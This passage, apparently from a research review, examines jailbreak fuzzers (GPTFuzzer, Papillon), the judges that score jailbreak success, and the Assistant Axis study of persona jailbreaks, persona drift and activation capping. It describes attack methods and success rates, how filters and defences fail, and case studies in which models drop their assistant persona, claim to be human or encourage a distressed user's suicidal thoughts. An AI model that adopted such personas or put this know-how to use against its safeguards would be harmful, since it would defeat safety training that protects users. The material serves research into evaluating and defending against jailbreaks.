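- *AJF* (2025), which introduces a competing method, gives GPTFuzzer a success rate of about 67% on a 2025 version of GPT-4o.
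- *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026) uses GPTFuzzer's questions to test a different method on Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 Nano.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the failed-seed test on the leading models of 2026. A useful repeat would need seeds that had failed on those models, an equal number of tries with the bare questions, and people checking the replies counted as successful jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduces 30 published attacks and can run them all with the same questions and judge, so researchers can now standardise at least part of such a test. Until someone repeats the test, GPTFuzzer's success rates are evidence only about safety training in 2023 and early 2024.

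### Limits and disclosure

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer depends on human-written seeds, so the templates it generates tend to share the seeds' structure and expressions, and it is unlikely to discover an entirely new type of jailbreak. A model that resists GPTFuzzer may therefore still be vulnerable to other types of jailbreak.

The method also leaves the harmful question unchanged in the prompt, so a filter could check it for suspicious keywords however much the surrounding story had changed. The experiments mostly measure the target models' safety training, and a product with a good filter might block many of the same prompts.

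Yu and colleagues are sceptical of two simpler defences. A blacklist of known templates would be hard to keep complete and could block legitimate prompts. Training the model on templates that a fuzzer finds would be expensive and might not protect against those the fuzzer hasn't found. The results on rewording suggest that such training can still help, because it carries over to some new variants. The researchers recommend fuzzing both to produce training examples and to test defences afterwards. A developer who does both would need different templates for each, or the test would only measure how well the model has memorised its training examples.

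Before publishing, the researchers informed the companies whose commercial models they had tested. They consulted their university's ethics board, which said the work needed no approval because it involved no human subjects. They released the program and the judge publicly, but shared the generated templates only with people who had a verified university email address, and only for research.

The GPTFuzzer researchers argue that publishing their work adds little risk, because human-written templates already worked so well. This is convincing for the ChatGPT of June 2023, where the best human-written template succeeded on 99% of questions, but much less so for Llama 2, where the program's best template succeeded three times as often as the best human-written one. Withholding the templates also gives limited protection when anyone can run the program to make new ones. But developers needed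 a working program to test their own models, and withholding it would have made the results much harder for other researchers to check.

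## Later fuzzers and the judges that score them

GPTFuzzer needs templates written by people and a judge to identify which variants worked. *Papillon* (2024) describes a later fuzzer that starts without any templates, and reports success rates of 80% on GPT-4 and 82% on Google's Gemini-Pro. This fuzzer still needs an automatic judge, because reading replies by hand is too slow to guide a search. The judge's verdicts determine which prompts the fuzzer keeps, and often which ones the researchers count as successes in their final results.

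### Similar rates from different tests

Papillon and GPTFuzzer have almost the same headline rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but their tests had little else in common:

| | GPTFuzzer (2023) | Papillon (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three, plus nine on which the researchers tried the finished templates | Seven in the main comparison |
| Questions | 100 from two public datasets | A subset of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests |
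| Query budget | 50,000 for all the questions together | 100 for each question |
| Judge | A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies | A similar classifier, then a language model that rates the reply from 1 to 10 |
| Separate filters tested | None | Three, and two combinations |
| Rate on Llama 2 | 60% | 58% |

GPTFuzzer's 60% is the share of questions that a single template got Llama 2 to answer, with one try at each. Papillon's 58% is the share for which the fuzzer found a working prompt within 100 queries, which could differ for each question. The 60% is evidence that a reusable template exists, and the 58% is evidence that a persistent search often succeeds.

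The "template" in TemplateFuzz, a fuzzer from 2026, is the formatting around a chat, such as the markers between turns, not a jailbreak template. The fuzzer varies this formatting, so its success rates concern a different weakness from the one GPTFuzzer tests.

Rates are easier to compare within one study. *Papillon* ran five other attack methods, including GPTFuzzer, on the same questions with the same limit of 100 queries. It also tested Papillon against three defences: a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability; SmoothLLM, which makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt and compares the replies; and Llama Guard, an early guard classifier, built on Llama 2, that labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

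| Model | GPTFuzzer | Papillon | With perplexity filter | With SmoothLLM | With Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38% | 58% | 58% | 56% | 58% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 40% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Guanaco-7B | 18% | 98% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 88% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 64% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 80% | 80% | 78% | 64% |
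| Gemini-Pro | 10% | 82% | 72% | 58% | not reported |

The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM work best against garbled or fragile text, but Papillon's prompts read like ordinary language. Llama Guard made more difference on the two OpenAI models, and combining it with SmoothLLM lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4 to 52%. None of these defences fairly represents the filters around a commercial model in 2026.

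Papillon's lead over GPTFuzzer on GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the table may be. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a set of only 50 questions. Papillon's success rate on Gemini-Pro was also 82% with a budget of 100 queries, 72% with 125 and 68% with 150. Extra queries can't make a search less successful, so the 14-point gap probably reflects chance differences between runs. (The abstract's figure for Gemini-Pro, 74%, is within the same range.) A ten-point drop after adding a filter is therefore weak evidence that the filter had any effect.

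GPTFuzzer's rates also depend on who runs it. Zhou and colleagues' rerun, described in the previous section, agrees fairly well with *Papillon*'s on Vicuna (93% and 90%) and Llama 2 (31% and 38%). But the rates were 35% and 88% on GPT-3.5, and 0% and 22% on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The two reruns may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but both used the same program and the same model for the GPT-4 test.

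The limit of 100 queries probably favours Papillon, whose developers set the limit. They note that GCG, one of the other methods, had 500 steps in its original test, and say the lower limit is a likely reason for GCG's poor results.

The main comparison also has no control for repetition. Nguyen and colleagues got a 50% success rate on Llama 2 just by trying each AdvBench request 100 times, or 42% when they informally checked the replies by hand. Papillon's 58% on the same model, with the same number of queries, is not much higher. The two studies used different judges and perhaps different randomness settings, so the true gap could be wider or narrower. But without a control, it is hard to attribute all of the 58% to Papillon's prompts.

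### Four kinds of response

Before a judge can score a reply, someone has to decide what counts as a jailbreak. Yu and colleagues, who built GPTFuzzer, distinguish four kinds of response. The example below imagines a persona prompt that tells the model to play a burglar, followed by a question about getting into a locked house:

| Kind of response | Example | Counts as a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
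| Full refusal | The model declines, and perhaps suggests calling a locksmith | No |
| Partial refusal | The model speaks as the burglar, who says he has gone straight and won't explain | No |
| Partial compliance | The burglar explains how to do it, then warns that it is illegal | Yes |
| Full compliance | The burglar explains how to do it, with no warning | Yes |

The two middle kinds, partial refusal and partial compliance, are the hardest to score. In a partial refusal, the model adopts the character's name, voice and attitude but withholds the requested content, and it may never use the stock phrases of a refusal. In partial compliance, the model may use those phrases while still giving the content. A judge based on style will tend to get both wrong. Persona prompts should produce many such replies, because they ask for a style as well as an answer.

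Yu and colleagues admit that even people find some replies hard to classify. Their four categories also don't measure the quality of a reply. A model playing a burglar may agree to help and then write nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor prohibited content.

### Five judges on the same replies

Yu and colleagues compared five candidate judges for GPTFuzzer on 1,540 ChatGPT replies that they had labelled by hand. They got the replies by putting each of 20 questions into each of 77 human-written templates, and they had kept those questions out of the classifier's training data.

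| Judge | Accuracy | Share of real jailbreaks found | False positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 87 minutes |
| Trained classifier | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |

Refusal-phrase matching counts a reply as a success unless it contains a phrase from a list, such as an apology followed by "I cannot". The error rates imply that only about 35% of the replies were jailbreaks, so a judge that called every reply a failure would have been right about 65% of the time. An accuracy of 71% is only about six points better. The moderation tool barely beat the 65% baseline, because it mainly detects openly toxic language.

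The trained classifier was the most accurate and took less than a minute, so it is a sensible choice for a fuzzer. But its 96% accuracy applies only to ChatGPT's replies to the original templates.

The effect of a judge's errors also depends on how common real jailbreaks are. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula. If α is the true share of successful replies, the judge will report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

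where TPR is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge finds and FPR is its false positive rate. For Yu and colleagues' classifier, with α at 35.5%, this is

0.941 × 0.355 + 0.027 × 0.645 ≈ 35.2%

so the two types of error almost cancel out. If the true share were 1% and the error rates stayed the same, the judge would report about 3.6%, more than three times too many. A judge can therefore look unbiased on an easily jailbroken model and still exaggerate badly on a well-protected one.

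### Stopping at the first apparent success

A fuzzer that works on one question at a time usually stops as soon as the judge reports a success. GPTFuzzer's and Papillon's single-question tests both worked this way. Each failed attempt is therefore another chance for the judge to report a success by mistake and end the search.

Suppose that none of the prompts works, and that the judge wrongly counts each failed try as a success with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The formula for repeated sampling then also gives the chance of at least one false success. With the classifier's false positive rate of 2.71% and 50 tries, this is

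1 − 0.9729^50 ≈ 75%

A fuzzer that had found nothing would therefore report success on about three-quarters of its questions. The figure is 24% after 10 tries and 94% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the same risk with a hypothetical judge that errs 1% of the time, which would still produce a false success on 39.5% of questions after 50 tries.

Both assumptions behind this calculation are unrealistic, so it is not an estimate of GPTFuzzer's error. A judge's mistakes are not independent, because a judge that misreads one harmless reply will probably misread similar ones. In the extreme case, the judge might always be wrong about 2.71% of the questions and always right about the others, so the chance of a false success would stay at 2.71% however many tries the fuzzer had. But if the search drifts towards replies that the judge gets wrong, the error could rise.

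The false positive rate isn't fixed either, because plain refusals are easy to recognise and a well-protected model produces many of them. Before fuzzing, Yu and colleagues counted only about 96 successes among Llama 2's 7,700 replies. If the trained classifier scored those replies, as seems likely, its false positive rate on them was no higher than 1.25%, even if all 96 were mistakes. At that rate, 47% of searches would still produce a false success within 50 independent tries, but the real false positive rate was presumably much lower.

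An experiment in *Papillon* gives more direct evidence that false successes affect a search. The researchers ran the fuzzer once with a classifier like GPTFuzzer's as its only guide, and once with a second judge that also checked whether the reply addressed the question. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply was harmful and relevant.

| Model | Classifier only | Both judges |
|---|---|---|
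| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 36% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 40% | 80% |
| Gemini-Pro | 42% | 82% |

The stricter judge led to a higher success rate, probably because the classifier alone accepted replies that were harmful in tone or content but did not answer the question. The fuzzer then stopped with most of its budget unused, and those replies failed the final scoring. A lax judge can therefore make an attack look better than it is if the same judge does the final count, and worse if a stricter one does. Papillon's rates vary a lot between runs, so some of the difference may be chance, but the rate rose on all seven models.

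*Papillon* also reports a check in which 30 volunteers agreed that all 166 outputs that the second judge had scored at least 8 out of 10 were jailbreaks. This is good evidence that high scores were trustworthy. But only three outputs in the check had scored lower, and the volunteers rejected just one of those, so the check can't show how often the judge would pass a failed jailbreak.

### Answers that are empty or degraded

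*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* grew out of an attempt to reproduce an earlier paper's claim that translating requests into a less common language had a 43% success rate on GPT-4. The earlier paper had printed the beginning of an apparently dangerous reply. When the researchers repeated the test, they found the full replies mostly vacuous or incoherent. They found the same with several other jailbreaks.

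In one of their examples, a model playing a persona laughs like a villain, swears, and agrees to help, but then only repeats the user's request in fragments. Two existing judges, one of them OpenAI's moderation tool, scored this as a complete jailbreak, even though the response contained nothing that would help someone carry out the request.

The researchers' own judge, StrongREJECT, gives a language model the question and the reply and asks whether the reply is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The score is

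(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets (0.5 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal gets 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

To test this, the researchers paid five people to label replies from four models to 60 questions under 17 jailbreaks. They included Dolphin, whose developers had removed its safety training, because the other three models gave too few harmful replies for a useful test. The researchers took the median of the five labels for each of 1,361 replies and compared it with the scores from nine judges, six of which are in the table. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and a positive average error means that a judge's scores were too high on average. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking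 on GPT-3.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the reverse order.

| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with a prompted model | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT as a small trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

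Refusal-phrase matching overstated harm by nearly half the scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, so a researcher who used it to choose the most dangerous jailbreak might well have chosen one of the least useful. In Yu and colleagues' test, the same type of judge erred the other way, missing two-thirds of the real jailbreaks. The two studies may have used different lists of phrases, and they scored different kinds of replies. Yu and colleagues scored ChatGPT's replies to persona-style templates, and those replies may include stock warnings alongside the requested content. Many of the jailbreaks in the later study led to replies with no refusal and no substance. Because this type of judge can err in either direction, there is no simple way to correct its scores.

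#### Does a jailbreak make the model less capable?

A model might give an empty answer because it is still partly refusing, or because the jailbreak has made it less able to answer. The researchers ran two further experiments with 37 jailbreaks to tell these causes apart.

The first experiment used 313 harmful questions to test Dolphin. Since Dolphin answers such questions even without a jailbreak, any difference in its scores should come from the jailbreak's effect on its ability. The second experiment tested GPT-4o by applying the jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at getting protected models to stop refusing tended to produce worse answers.

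This helps to explain why judges that only check for refusal overstate success. The pattern is a tendency across a set of jailbreaks, though, and some of them did little damage. On the 313 harmful questions, the best single method averaged 0.74 on GPT-4o, while most scored below 0.3. Choosing the best of all the jailbreaks for each question raised the average to 0.95, but that allows dozens of tries per question, and the judge could score any of them wrongly.

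The loss of ability may also matter less for stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* argues that leading models keep their abilities when jailbroken. A low score for an old jailbreak on an old model is therefore little reassurance that it would score low on a new model.

#### Three judges, three rankings

Differences between judges can reverse a study's conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three small models with a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The results for two of the attacks, averaged over the three models, were:

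| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction template | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the least successful under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies that the classifier's selection method had picked for Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model had treated the prompt as a translation exercise and just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

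The science-fiction template is closer to the make-believe prompts that people shared in 2023, and a difference in strictness between judges doesn't alone explain its results. The classifier accepted most of the translation replies and none of the stories. It may score narrative poorly because it was trained on pairs of ordinary answers in which people had preferred one to the other. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to know the reason, because they had no independent labels for the individual replies. They also hadn't validated their version of StrongREJECT, which used a different language model from the original.

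Chang and colleagues, whose 150 small models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, compared their judge with human labels and found that it counted many refusals as compliance but few compliant replies as refusals. They corrected their average failure rate for these errors. Other researchers can do the same only if they have labelled a sample of replies from their own experiments.

### Six judges on human-labelled replies

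Researchers usually validate a judge on their own data, so it is hard to know which judge to trust. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges that recur in recent work. HarmBench uses a classifier trained for the task. JailbreakBench prompts a language model for a single verdict, and JailbreakRadar prompts one to apply three criteria. StrongREJECT uses the scoring described above. JADES splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the reply and judges only those.

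Five of the six judges need a general-purpose language model. Mu used the same model for all five, so that differences between them would come from their methods. All six then scored two sets of replies that people had already labelled.

The first set has 400 replies, some of them refusals, from four models under five types of jailbreak, including prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection. Three people labelled each reply as failed, partly successful or successful, and Mu counted the last two as successes. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the replies, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%.

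The second set is harder. It has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them an outright refusal, and people had labelled only 73 as successful jailbreaks. Calling every reply a failure would give an accuracy of 78%. The counts below follow from the percentages that Mu reports:

| Judge | Accuracy | Replies counted as successes | Of those, wrongly counted | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
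| JADES | 95.2% | 77 | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 80 | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 85 | 30 | 18 |

JailbreakBench's judge had an accuracy of 85.5% but a precision of only 64.7%, meaning that about a third of the replies it counted as jailbreaks were not. Its total was still fairly close to the human count, at 85 jailbreaks (26% of replies) compared with 73 (22%), because the 18 it missed partly offset the 30 it wrongly added. A judge can therefore produce a success rate close to the human one while misclassifying many individual replies, which is a serious fault if it guides a fuzzer.

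Even JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failures in the first set and 3.9% in the second as successes. At the 3.9% rate, the chance of at least one false success in 50 independent failed tries would be 86%. This again overstates the danger for a model that mostly gives plain refusals, but it suggests that even with better judges, it is still not safe to stop at the first apparent success without checking the reply.

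#### How far to trust the comparison

JADES beat StrongREJECT by only 11 replies in the first set and 7 in the second, so a different sample could narrow or reverse its lead. The gap between these two and JailbreakBench's judge is more convincing because it appears in both sets.

Mu points out that the developers of two of the judges made the sets, JADES's developers the first and JailMeter's the second. Their views about what counts as a jailbreak may have influenced the labels, which could have helped JADES on the first set. That doesn't explain why JADES also did best on the second set, where JailMeter was not among the top three.

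Using one language model for five of the judges makes the comparison fairer but less realistic, since a judge designed for a different model may have done worse than it normally would. Mu also used the prompted version of StrongREJECT and left out the small trained one. The results are therefore better evidence about methods of judging than about the judges researchers download.

Both sets are in English, and neither contains replies from a leading model of 2026. The human labels are also imperfect. The three people who labelled the first set agreed closely, at 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but some of the judges' apparent errors may be cases on which people would also differ. Others may come from a different definition of success. JailbreakRadar's second criterion accepts a reply that only expresses willingness to help, so its judge will disagree with people who wanted an actual answer,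 even if it applies its own rules correctly.

Reporting the two types of error separately makes such differences easier to see. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which proposes another judging method, does this for each classifier it tests. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend using separate judges to guide an attack and to score it, and saving every reply so that others can rescore it. With saved replies, a researcher could settle much of the disagreement about GPTFuzzer's success rate on GPT-4 by having people read the replies that were counted as successes.

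A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. StrongREJECT's judge is instructed to rate how convincing a reply is, so a fluent invention can score well. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge that also considers whether the answer is valid, and compares it with StrongREJECT, JADES, a judge that can search the web, and a version of JADES that checks claims against Wikipedia. Factual checking may be especially useful for persona and science-fiction prompts, because fiction calls for plausible made-up details. It matters less for requests such as a threatening letter, where the text itself does the harm and there are no facts to check.

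## The Assistant Axis: what a persona changes inside a model

In the tests described so far, a judge scores only a model's replies to prompts. These tests can show that a persona prompt works, but not what it changes in the model. Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while it plays a character, compare them with the numbers it computes when it answers normally, and alter them to see how the replies change.

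In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure how far a model has moved from its assistant persona, the default helpful character that developers train it to play. They studied three open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When they pushed the models back towards the assistant persona, persona jailbreaks failed much more often.

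### Activations and directions

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It processes each token in successive stages, or layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations.

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers that can be treated as a position, just as two numbers give a town's position on a map. A direction is a particular mix of those numbers, like north-east on the map. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation lies along it, just as one can measure how far north-east a town lies. Earlier research had found directions that correspond to recognisable behaviour, such as flattering the user or refusing a request.

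Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it writes. If steering changes a behaviour, the direction has some causal influence on it, whereas a projection can only show that the two are correlated.

### Playing 275 roles

Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles with the help of a language model, including ordinary occupations, such as editor, and stranger characters, such as a ghost or a hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role. They also collected 1,200 replies to the same questions from each model as its normal self.

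Another language model then judged whether each reply fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying itself as an AI, or didn't play it at all. The researchers dropped the last group and, for each role, averaged the activations separately over the full and partial role-play replies. This produced between 377 and 463 "role vectors" per model.

To find out how the roles differed, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the next most, and so on. In all three models, the main direction had roles such as consultant, reviewer and evaluator at one end and bard, ghost and trickster at the other. The order of the roles along it was very similar in every pair of models, with correlations above 0.92.

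The researchers then measured where the default Assistant lay along each direction, on a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. It was only 0.03 from one end of the main direction, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end of each of the next nine, so it was fairly ordinary on those nine.

The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average activation of the fully played roles. Any two groups differ somewhat in their averages, so this difference alone would prove little. The main direction of variation among the roles is better evidence because it points roughly the same way as the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

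The axis covers only part of what happens inside a model. On ordinary chat replies, all the role directions together accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the reply's topic and sentence structure.

#### Where the axis comes from

A base model has had no assistant training, so it has no default Assistant to find. Lu and colleagues instead fed the trained Gemma model's replies to the base version of Gemma and repeated the analysis. The main direction was almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. Since the base model was only reading text that the trained model had written, this shows that it already distinguished these kinds of speaker, but not that it would speak as any of them when generating its own text.

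In a second test, the researchers took the axis from the trained versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B, used it to steer the base versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led the models to describe more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that the Assistant is a character assembled from others in the pretraining data, but the support isn't independent because Jack Lindsey co-wrote both papers.

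A model that takes on a role also seems to keep some of the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, to look for features that bring out the Assistant's typical traits. On average, these features were active in about 82% of samples when the model spoke as the Assistant and 57% when it played a role. Every role had at least one of them active almost all the time. A persona prompt therefore probably shifts the balance between characters rather than replacing one with another.

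### The jailbreak test and its dataset

For persona jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues used a dataset from *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023). Shah and colleagues had tested whether a language model could write persona prompts that until then had taken people hours. They listed 43 categories of harm that developers try to block, such as disinformation and xenophobia. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one question, invented five characters willing to answer it, and wrote three persona prompts for each character.

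The researchers collected three replies to each prompt, or 1,935 per model. As a control, they also asked each question 20 times without a persona. Another copy of GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies without a persona | Harmful replies with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.2% | 42.5% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.2% | 35.9% |

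These figures are averages over single replies, so repeated tries don't inflate them. The judge undercounted harmful replies. In a check against 300 hand-labelled replies, it missed about a third of the harmful ones, and 91% of those it flagged were harmful. If the same error rates applied to GPT-4's replies, its true figure would be about 59%.

Claude 2 did worst of the three models, although its predecessor had resisted well-known persona prompts. GPTFuzzer's results on Claude 2 also suggested that this resistance didn't extend to unfamiliar characters.

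Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a question from this dataset, in which they count 44 categories of harm. They put the persona in the system message. Their judge, a DeepSeek model, agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 replies. The three models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the question.

#### What the control measures

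The gap between those two ranges is very large, but failed safety training explains only part of it, because many of the questions are harmless on their own. One is a request for good ways to reduce a business's overhead costs, which becomes a request for help with a crime only if the person answering is a tax evader. Another, in Shah and colleagues' study, is a request to describe the roles of men and women in society.

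Without a persona, such a question asks for nothing harmful, so a safe answer to it is not a refusal. The persona prompt makes the model more willing to give harmful content, but it also changes what the question asks for. A better control would ask directly, without a persona, for the harmful content that the persona version implies. Other questions in the dataset are openly about crimes such as ransomware attacks, and for those the question without a persona is a fair control. Separate results for the two kinds of question would show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

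Using the system message also matters, since it made one persona prompt far more effective on GPT-4 in Wei and colleagues' tests. Users of commercial chat products normally can't write the system message, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can.

### Steering towards the Assistant

When Lu and colleagues steered the models towards the Assistant end of the axis, the rate of harmful replies fell significantly. Steering them away from it raised the rate slightly, until the steering became so strong that the text deteriorated.

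Refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases, the model still answered but gave a harmless response. For example, Llama had been playing an extremist and recommending sabotage against companies that damage the environment. After steering, it suggested organising a boycott and reporting the companies to regulators.

Refusals did not rise as much as harmful replies fell, which suggests that the axis does not simply control refusal. The steered models seem to have answered the question much as an assistant would have if nobody had mentioned the character. This is easy when the question is harmless in itself, so the design of the dataset may explain part of the result.

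A redirected answer can drop the persona and still fail to identify the harm in the request. In one case, Qwen was playing a human trafficker and was asked about choosing targets. The steered reply treated this as a question about recruiting employees, but it also mentioned identifying people who might be vulnerable.

A separate experiment tested how the axis affects role-play in general. The researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally play while still identifying themselves as AI. They asked the models questions such as "What is your name?" When Qwen was steered away from the Assistant while playing the debugger, it stopped giving its own name and introduced itself as a human software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, all three models tended towards a mystical, theatrical style.

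This describes what a persona prompt may do more specifically than the idea of competing objectives, in which instructions to play a character conflict with the training to refuse. Part of the safety training seems to be attached to the Assistant character, so a model that has moved away from that character is less likely to behave as it was trained to, even though its weights are the same.

### Persona drift

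A model can also move away from the Assistant when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. To study it, they had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and the philosophy of AI. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns.

All three models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding, and mostly stayed there in conversations about writing. They drifted much further in conversations about emotional problems and about whether an AI has experiences. The pattern held with three different models playing the user, but real people might steer the conversations differently.

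The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but it predicted the change from the previous turn poorly. The model's position therefore depends more on what the user has just said than on a gradual build-up, although long conversations can lead users to say different things. Practical questions and requests to edit a text kept the model near the Assistant end of the axis. Emotional disclosures, requests for writing in a particular voice, and demands that the model describe its inner life moved it away.

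The same effect can undo a jailbreak. In one test, the first message had Qwen play a criminal who sells inside information, and Qwen's projection on the axis started low. The user then mixed illegal requests with ordinary requests for explanations and advice, and the ordinary requests raised the projection. Qwen consistently answered the earlier illegal requests but refused a later one in half of the repeated runs.

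Drift can have serious consequences. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama gradually presented itself as having a special bond with the user and eventually encouraged their suicidal thoughts. The researchers chose cases like this to illustrate the problem, so they aren't evidence of how often it happens.

### Distance from the Assistant and harm

If moving away from the Assistant made a model dangerous in itself, distance along the axis would closely predict harmful replies. Lu and colleagues tested this by having each model play each of the 275 roles and answer each of ten unrelated questions in separate conversations, for a total of 2,750 openings. They followed each opening with 440 questions from the jailbreak dataset, one at a time, and measured how often the reply was harmful.

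Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies. Across all openings, the correlation between distance from the Assistant end and the rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring these figures shows that distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

How often a model gives harmful answers also depends on the character it plays. An angel and a demon were at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures how unlike the Assistant a character is, not whether it is good or bad. The researchers interpret this to mean that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

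A filter that blocked every reply far from the Assistant would therefore block the angel as well as the demon. Like the filters that Shen and colleagues considered, it would struggle to tell jailbreaks from harmless role-play. The measure may still be useful as a warning sign, because a model near the Assistant end seems fairly safe from this kind of failure, and a developer could check the other replies more closely.

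### Activation capping

Steering changes every token, even when the model is behaving normally, and too much of it damages the replies. Lu and colleagues therefore tried a method that acts only when the model has moved too far. They call it activation capping, though it sets a minimum:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. If the projection is 4, then min(4 − 10, 0) = −6, so the formula adds 6v and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, then min(12 − 10, 0) = 0, so the formula leaves h unchanged.

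The researchers applied capping to Qwen and Llama but not Gemma. It had to act on several layers at once to be useful. They tried different groups of layers and different minimums to find settings that cut harmful replies without making the model less capable. The best settings used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with a minimum close to the average projection of the Assistant's replies.

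With these settings, harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. The researchers measured capability with four tests:

| Test | What it measures | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | School-level mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

The models did about as well as before, and some settings raised the scores slightly. Capping also helped in the case studies. Qwen still played the criminal selling inside information, but it refused the illegal requests or suggested legal alternatives. In the conversation with the distressed user, Llama recognised the signs of an emergency and encouraged contact with other people.

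#### How much the cap leaves

The starting rates were very high, so a 60% cut still leaves many harmful replies. A model that gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the prompts would still give them to about 26% to 35%, many times the rate for the same questions without a persona. The prompts were also fixed in advance, and nobody adapted the persona to a capped model, as a fuzzer would. The test therefore provides little evidence of how capping would hold up against a determined attacker.

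The 60% may be a little optimistic too, because the researchers chose the best of many settings using the same kind of test they report. A setting can look best partly by luck, so a fresh set of prompts would probably show a somewhat smaller reduction. The case studies are a useful separate check, but there are few of them.

None of the four capability tests measures creative writing or role-play, the abilities that capping is most likely to harm. A playwright or a game designer may want characters that are far from the Assistant. Qwen kept playing a role under the cap, which is encouraging, but it is one example. Before using capping in a product, a developer would need to check whether it makes fictional characters, such as villains, bland.

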